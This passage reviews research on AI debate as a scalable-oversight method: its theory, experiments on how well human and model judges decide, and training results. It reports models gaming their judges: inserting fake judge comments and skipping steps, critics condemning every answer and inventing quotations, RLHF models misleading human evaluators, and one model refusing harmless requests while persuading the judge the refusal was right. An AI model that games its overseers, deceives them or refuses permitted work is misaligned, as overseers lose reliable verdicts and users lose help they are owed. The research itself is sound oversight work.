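Alice would write much less if she broke her argument down only where Bob objects. Suppose her own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation has a million steps. If Alice writes her own 1,000 and then explains only the one Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But this method also lets her include steps whose answers neither debater knows. If exactly one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and Bob cannot tell which, he has to ask her to explain them all, which brings the total back to a million.

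Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In a debate about factors, he could multiply two primes of his own, show the product to a fresh copy of Alice and ask whether it has a factor in some range. If the copy wrongly says no, he can prove it wrong by producing the factor. But the copy may say that it doesn't know. Bob could count this against Alice only if he showed that the new problem is about as hard as the old one, and the researchers had no general way to do that.

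The proof treats human judgement as an oracle that correctly answers any question small enough to put to it. If people made the same mistake on every question of some kind, the protocol would reach the wrong result even though the proof still held.

A second version of the protocol allows for random variation in the judge's answers. Alice reports how likely the judge is to say yes at each step, and Bob can dispute the probability. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes settling a dispute by drawing 192d² log 100 independent answers from the judge to the same question, where d is about 150K and K measures how strongly small changes in the judge's answers can affect the final result. If K is 1, the judge has to answer between 20 and 30 million times, depending on the base of the logarithm. This number counts as constant in the theory because it does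 not grow with the length of the task, but no person could answer that many times. A working system may need far fewer answers than the proof specifies.

Holland and colleagues also point out that a debate can end in a correct verdict and still influence what the judge believes about other matters. A proof about verdicts does not limit this influence. Many different arguments may win, and a debater can choose among them to suggest something about another matter. Alice could shift her reported probabilities by amounts too small to change the outcome, and the information these shifts carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

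### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover–estimator debate lets the honest side win without finding the flaw. Alice, now the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability, which Alice can dispute. The debate continues on the claim she disputes, until it reaches one that the judge can decide.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, but that one is certainly false, so the conclusion fails. Alice must then find a mistake in his probabilities. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, which makes Bob's 90 per cent only slightly too low. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains little. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one per cent.

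A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true conclusion by adding a little doubt to every claim that supports it. Alice's argument has to be stable to prevent this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls a division of a claim ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main answer changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the smaller answers have little effect on the main answer.

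For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn the majority, about a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong. That is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a claim depends on 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100.

The main theorem has two parts, known as completeness and soundness, and d stands for the number of rounds:

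- **Completeness:** if Alice can find a stable division and answer every question in it, telling the truth earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her average reward to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

If Alice answers only 70 per cent of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can keep her to roughly 70 per cent of what she would earn by always telling the truth. Soundness does not require her arguments to be stable, so an unstable argument for a false answer still fails on average. However, Alice also loses with some true answers. She may know the answer and be able to answer every smaller question, yet have no efficient and stable way to divide the problem. This may often be true of mathematical proofs, since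 one bad step can ruin them, and the paper suggests handing the proof parts of an argument to a proof checker.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent pieces of evidence. They leave open how often real questions have such evidence and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. In the discussion below their post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol can avoid accepting dishonest arguments without solving that problem, by rejecting both kinds.

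The theorem also falls short of providing a usable Bob. The bound on his computing grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round, and for ten claims that factor alone exceeds a billion. The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses a procedure that needs the right answers in advance, so in practice training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee holds on average over many questions and can fail on a particular one. (The July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability wrongly.) The judge is again an oracle, consulted only on the last small claim.

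*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to averages. In its protocol, Alice says whether each smaller claim is true or false. Bob can win at once by showing that her division is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks one of the claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that claim.

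Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, when most of the 99 do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so checking one at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50 of 99, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules allow him to reject her argument without knowing which paper is wrong.

Over d rounds he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Checking the whole tree, with 99 claims under each claim, would require 970,299 judgements.

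Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on a given division if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. With any such protocol, the number of judgements that Bob and the judge together need grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. A single round with 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000 if one false step is enough to make the argument fail, and ρ = 10 if it takes 100. Under these assumptions, better debate rules cannot greatly reduce the number of judgements that a long, fragile argument requires. Doing so would take a more robust argument for the same conclusion, or knowledge of how people judge that makes some of the questions unnecessary.

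### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. This measures the judge's share of the work, not the debaters'. For problems that debate can efficiently decide, it grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

The method resembles doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the position of one he says is wrong. For a computation of a million operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to learn the position and three more to check the operation. For a trillion operations, the judge would read about 43 bits in total. Because the judge reads so little and decides by a fixed rule, being persuasive gives a debater almost no advantage.

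But that judge is an algorithm that reads each bit without error and applies a rule everyone knows in advance, whereas a person has to interpret a claim and decide whether it is true. The debaters also have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty operation. If he couldn't, the judge could read his 20 bits perfectly and still check the wrong place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited power and when the questions are about human values.

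## How accurately judges decide when stronger systems argue

Proofs about debate can assume a judge who never errs, while experiments measure how often people and models reach the right verdict. In most experiments, researchers tell ordinary chat models to argue without training them to persuade a particular judge.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts such as science-fiction stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate the answers in one or two turns, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results by hiding the story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters quoted. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that this worked only with skilled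 human debaters, not with GPT-4.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues got language models to debate well on the same task. In their main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Human judges did better than model judges under every protocol.

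This result is hard to extend to other tasks because the judge could not read the story. Such a judge needs quotations from it, and a stronger debater may find better ones. Accuracy could then rise because the judge sees more evidence, even if the judge is no better at telling a sound argument from a misleading one. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article itself without a debate.

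### When the judge has all the evidence

To test debate without this advantage, Kenton and colleagues added maths, logic, science and image questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but often did no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text questions, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself, also became less accurate.

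In some comparisons, the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also accepted fewer of the right ones. The model was right on 84 per cent of the text questions with no hidden article, so the two effects roughly cancelled out for the best judge, while weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate than with a lone consultant. A developer might still prefer debate for training, where rewarding a wrong answer can do more harm than failing to reward a right one.

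The same study varied the strength of the debaters, using four models and a version of the strongest that picked the best of four drafts. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but mainly when the judge could not see the article. On the other text questions, the debaters were about equally persuasive and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater, although a weaker judge gave somewhat similar results. Each debater made only an opening statement, so the experiment could not show whether stronger models are better at rebutting lies.

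*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Ethan Elasky and colleagues, May 2026) helps explain why the results vary. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A 

critic, a copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge labelled it correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

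The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. Debate raised this score in three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
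|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

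Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate made no difference, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. In all five pairings, models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

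In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability to spot mistakes, so it would usually miss any error the critic missed. Most of the benefit came from rejecting bad work. The rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones barely changed. Rebuttals after the first critique changed almost nothing.

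Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings cannot establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which matters more, and the three successful pairings also had the most capable models. A simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pairing, to 7.3 points. The critic had no incentive to mislead, because it could agree with the proposer and both could win. The study therefore shows that a critic can catch honest mistakes, but it does not test whether a judge can resist a capable system that is trying to deceive it.

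### People who start with the wrong belief

Human judges often have an opinion before the debate begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one consultant. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, only 49 per cent kept it.

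Carro and colleagues tested less familiar topics in October 2026, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of their human judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028). After consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change well within chance.

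The study collected 507 human decisions, but it divided them among five conditions, so the debate result is based on far fewer. The people who heard debates also started 10 points lower than those who heard a consultant, which left them more room to improve. And 57.6 per cent is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A developer could use debate more safely by accepting only confident verdicts. In the pooled data from people who judged debates, 61 per cent of verdicts were correct, rising to 75 per cent among those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28 per cent of verdicts met that threshold, so the developer would need another way to settle the rest.

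Debate had mixed effects on model judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, three other proprietary models showed no significant change, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, while the small ones may have been too weak to assess the arguments. Debate might therefore work best when the judge is only moderately weaker than the debaters. The human results do not fully fit this explanation, since people were presumably the furthest behind the debaters and still improved.

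A debate can correct a false belief and still reward good rhetoric. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewriting one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The four kinds of rewriting had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 points for logical fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. None of these effects was statistically significant by itself, so the experiment doesn't show which kind worked. It also gave these techniques to only one side, whereas two copies of a trained model would both have them, and the effects might partly cancel out.

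People who noticed the rewriting were less affected by it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might therefore help, and this would be easy to test, but the difference could also arise because better judges already do so.

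Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The gap could reflect a bias towards the first speaker, but there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the cases in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier to solve. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite, a significant advantage for the second speaker, in an experiment on moral and other subjective questions with a model as judge. Having both sides write at the same time, and showing the judge their arguments in both orders, removes most of the order effect in either direction.

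### Persuasion without an opponent

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion used conversations rather than debates. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

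The debaters practiced for eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, with messages of about 50 words instead of nearly 300. This suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more information more quickly. In a separate experiment, AI systems raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did.

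These results show that AI systems can easily influence people, but they are weaker evidence about debate because nobody in the conversations challenged what the AI said. In a debate, an equally capable opponent could write just as much and point out what was false or missing. Policy opinions also have no correct answer, so a larger shift in opinion does not mean a larger error.

The results are more directly relevant to consultancy and to ordinary work where an AI system explains its own output to the person who has to approve it. They also give a reason to limit the length of arguments in debates.

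### Designing for errors that people share

Asking more people does not remove a systematic error, because most of them make it for the same reason. The proofs for doubly-efficient and prover–estimator debate do not account for such errors.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes the weaker assumption that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever the debate asks a person one of these, he can replace the answer with any other. If debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions.

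Suppose ε is 1 per cent and Alice argues that caffeine helps students learn. People may consistently misjudge whether a study had a suitable control group. If questions about control groups make up at most 1 per cent of all questions, Bob can overturn every answer to them, so Alice needs enough other evidence to win without them. This holds even if nobody knows in advance that people are bad at judging control groups.

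It is hard to decide which questions the 1 per cent is a share of. People may be right about 99 per cent of the questions they meet in ordinary life, while trained debaters steer every debate towards the remaining 1 per cent. Developers can observe which questions debates reach, and could measure the share among those instead. But these questions may be unusual, so evidence about everyday judgement would not show that people answer 99 per cent of them correctly.

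Bob's rule would also be far too long to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate starts, asking it whether it would reject each question, and testing it on a sample to check that it does not reject too many. That copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this. It is also unclear how well the method works when the debaters have limited computing power.

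In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Dai adds that the questions relevant to any one statement may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If so, Bob could overturn all of them and defeat Alice even when she is right. Irving replies that larger teams with more time could sometimes check people's answers. Where they can't, he suggests that developers could raise ε until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He admits that this is not ideal. The safety margin would depend on how high ε can be while debate stays useful, regardless of the true error rate.

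### Juries

A jury is a simpler way to reduce the effect of one person's mistakes. If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 65 per cent of the time. With seven judges, this rises to about 71 per cent. Adding judges makes no difference if they all share the same bias. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that diverse juries might make it harder for debaters to exploit a judge's systematic errors, and Carro and colleagues tested the idea.

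The researchers grouped human judges into juries after collecting their individual verdicts. With simple voting, the juries' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debates to 62.5 per cent afterwards. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These were the largest gains for people in the study, but most of the improvement came from hearing the debates. About 61 per cent of the individual verdicts in the pool were correct, so simple voting added only a percentage point or so. Letting people discuss a debate after judging it did not improve accuracy.

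No voting method significantly improved the accuracy of model juries, and seven judges did no better than three. The test was difficult because the researchers assigned true beliefs to some judges and false beliefs to others, and gave each side a majority of one in half the panels. If every judge had kept its assigned belief, a majority vote would have been right exactly half the time.

Discussion improved accuracy only when the judges differed. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven judges with varied personas, drawn from a pool of five models, but fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the identical panels, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In the mixed panels, outnumbered judges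 were more likely to switch if they were wrong. Forcing three identical judges to agree lowered accuracy by about 5 points. A developer who uses several copies of one model as a jury may therefore get little protection from that model's biases. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so it is unclear which made the mixed panels better.

### Which experiments vary the debaters' strength

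Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes with capability in four games. At a gap of 400 rating points, they estimated that nested oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10.0 per cent in the backdoor game, and 9.4 per cent in Wargames (which they designed for the study). All four rates fall further for stronger systems. For comparison, they cite the safety requirement for civilian aircraft, a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 flight hours.

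These estimates reflect the abilities of both the judge and the debaters, so they do not show what happens to a fixed judge as debaters improve. The separate ratings do, and they show that judges in debate do about as well when debaters become more capable. In the experiments by Khan and by Kenton and colleagues, judges became more accurate as debaters improved, most clearly when the judge could not read the source text. None of the three studies found that judges did worse with stronger debaters.

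That is some evidence against the claim that greater capability helps the misleading side more, but the models tested are several generations old. Their developers had also trained them to be honest, which may make them bad at lying. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended a position they favoured, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. An honest debater may therefore win partly because its opponent was trained not to lie, and that advantage could disappear against a model that had learned to argue for either side equally well.

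The 2026 debate experiments measured accuracy or bias at particular levels of capability. Carro and colleagues used one debater model throughout, Liu and colleagues changed the style of the arguments, and Elasky and colleagues changed the judge whenever they changed the debater. Rahman's 2025 experiment also used a single debater model, and Hackenburg's compared AI systems with people. To measure how the accuracy of today's human judges changes as debaters get stronger, researchers would need to give similar groups of people the same hard questions, with weaker models debating for some groups and stronger models for others.

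## What happens when models are trained to win a judge's approval

Training tests a judge harder than the one-off debates in most experiments, because over thousands of attempts it becomes a search for wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts 5 per cent of ordinary wrong answers but 90 per cent of wrong answers in one particular style, and a model uses that style in 5 of every 1,000 wrong answers. A test before training would show that the judge accepts about 5.4 per cent of the model's wrong answers. If training spreads the style to all the model's wrong answers, the figure rises to 90 per cent, although the judge hasn't changed. Trial and error during training is enough to find the weakness.

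### Training on people's approval

An early experiment with human judges seemed to show this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, reward models stood in for human evaluators. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

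Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes to check an answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs and accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
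|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators remained careful, spending slightly longer on the programs the models wrote after training and trying slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

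The result is weaker than it looks. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, while the model being trained saw only its opening. They used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86 to 89 per cent as insufficient. Without that information, a model can raise its reward only by making its answers sound right.

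Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full passages and a newer model, which they prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, so the missing text cannot have been the only cause of the earlier hacking. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model.

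Chandna and colleagues' post includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that cutting long inputs is common practice and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators with no time to read it. But scalable oversight mainly concerns models that know more than their judges, and in this experiment neither the model nor its judge could usually have known the answer. The experiment shows that approval can rise without correctness when the reward does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The size of the effect in ordinary RLHF is unknown, though the critics accept that the risk is real.

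### Training with an opponent

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent this kind of hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. In the debate and single-player runs, they used the problems' known answers only to measure accuracy, not to set rewards. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

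In the single-player baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In debate, Bob criticises her solution before the judge decides. Alice's reward is the share of the judge's votes that favour her, and Bob's is the rest. A single model learns both roles, and neither the judge nor the other player sees its private reasoning.

The researchers tracked the quality of the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

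MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

Suppose Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, 87 per cent of its verdicts are correct and the MCC is 0.69. If Alice learns to make wrong answers convincing, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 24 wrong ones. In that case 75 per cent of its verdicts are still correct, but the MCC drops to 0.33 because the judge now accepts nearly every answer. The MCC also drops if a critic talks the judge into rejecting right answers. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

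When Alice trained without an opponent, her reward kept rising while the MCC steadily fell. Her accuracy on held-out problems rose and then declined. She adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and inserted fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

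For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with RLVR, using the known answers as the reward. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without an opponent, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with RLVR. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 per cent

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge instead of the answers.

That percentage is a rough estimate from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run. The analysis also treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which the researchers acknowledge makes the results look more certain than they are. If RLVR's true peak were 75.85 per cent, the lower end of its estimated range, the same two-point gain would be 66 per cent of the gap.

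The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they could easily train too long and end up with a worse model. The baseline's 72.6 per cent makes it look better than it would in practice, because the researchers needed the known answers to find that peak.

Some of the stability may come from slower learning. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and spent half of each batch on Bob's role, so Alice had practised less at any given step. A baseline trained at the same low rate would help separate the effect of slower learning from that of the opponent. There is some evidence that slower learning did not merely delay hacking. When the researchers matched debaters from different stages of training against each other, both roles seemed to have stopped improving about 40 per cent of the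 way through. Accuracy did not collapse after that point.

The researchers also trained on a fifth of the data. With RLVR, the model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, while the judge's rewards carried over to new problems more easily. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more readily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes whatever the question. A few problems on which hacking works could therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

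### A weaker judge and a longer debate

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Alice hacked this judge faster. Bob's critique slowed the hacking, and letting Alice reply to Bob slowed it further. With this extra round, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and only Bob's critique. In early tests, the extra round didn't help the normal judge because its verdicts were already stable.

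The debates in front of the weakened judge were not very honest. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and she replied in capital letters with accusations of her own. Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. On this view, Bob's lies don't matter if his attacks push Alice towards correct solutions.

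Bob stops being useful if he can win regardless of what Alice writes. Alice's accuracy collapsed in the early runs that Bob won through length alone, before the researchers limited his words. Kenton and colleagues therefore think that, with current models and protocols, debate training will by default produce players that hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also hypothesise more generally that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it.

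A debater who knows the truth may also fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. Bob improved only slowly, although another run showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict. This supports the premise that verdicts are only as good as the judge, since the judge often failed to use knowledge that was available.

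When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but training taught her to ignore the instruction and she reached a similar peak accuracy, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a mild test, and a model that had acquired a harmful aim through training might be harder to correct.

Two simpler ways of helping the judge did not work. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the model hacked it faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster. Debate worked better, but only on mathematics, where a critic can often point to a definite error. On subjective questions, Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

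### When the critic exploits the judge

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with less reassuring results. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed solutions to competition maths problems and another criticised them, with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposals became more accurate during training, improving more than with consultancy but less than with RLVR.

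In the four-turn version, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language. It often agreed with the proposal at first, then turned against it in the last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Proposals can improve even when the judge rejects most correct ones, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct proposals and 5 per cent of wrong ones. A correct proposal then receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours correct proposals. If the critic persuaded the judge to reject everything, this incentive would disappear.

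Wells and colleagues mainly blame the protocol's rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a proposal, gave it no incentive to be honest and always let it speak last. Using Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as a stronger judge delayed and reduced the problem but did not remove it. Developers could penalise unfounded criticism or have both sides write their final statements at the same time, but Wells and colleagues do not know whether such changes would produce a robust protocol or just a series of new failures. Their published curves come from a single random seed, and they had tuned the debate prompts more carefully than the consultancy prompt.

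Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the task. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems and recognise most correct solutions before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. Kenton's team used harder problems, so their model still had much to learn as both a solver and a critic.

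The word limits may be just as important. Wells's critic could write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) in a turn, compared with at most 150 words for Kenton's. Kenton's critic also exploited the judge when it had no limit, so both studies suggest that a critic with enough room to write will do so. Speaking last does not explain the difference, because Kenton's critic also spoke last in the main experiment. It may still contribute to the problem, since giving Alice the last word helped when the judge was weak.

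It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In Kenton's early runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, found almost no difference between a fixed critic and an optimised one. But they imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the best, which can only select behaviour the model already shows fairly often. Reinforcement learning can gradually build up tactics the model would almost never have tried at the start.

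### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it might be harder to hack than one that scores it immediately. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges of both kinds to reproduce the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard of quality. They then used each judge's scores as the reward for training other models on general requests.

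With judges that scored immediately, nearly all the models learned to earn top marks from them, but gpt-oss-120b gave the models' answers lower and lower scores. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, and they began to rise much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps.

The researchers then read some of the highly rated answers. In the 100 or so they inspected, one model based on Llama 3.1 8B consistently refused harmless requests and added text to persuade the judge that the refusal was correct. This had also fooled gpt-oss-120b, and rewriting its instructions several times did not help.

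The strategy also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90 per cent of the creative-writing questions in Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. That placed the model above several far more capable ones. The two other models that the team trained did not do as well, so training does not always produce such an effective strategy.

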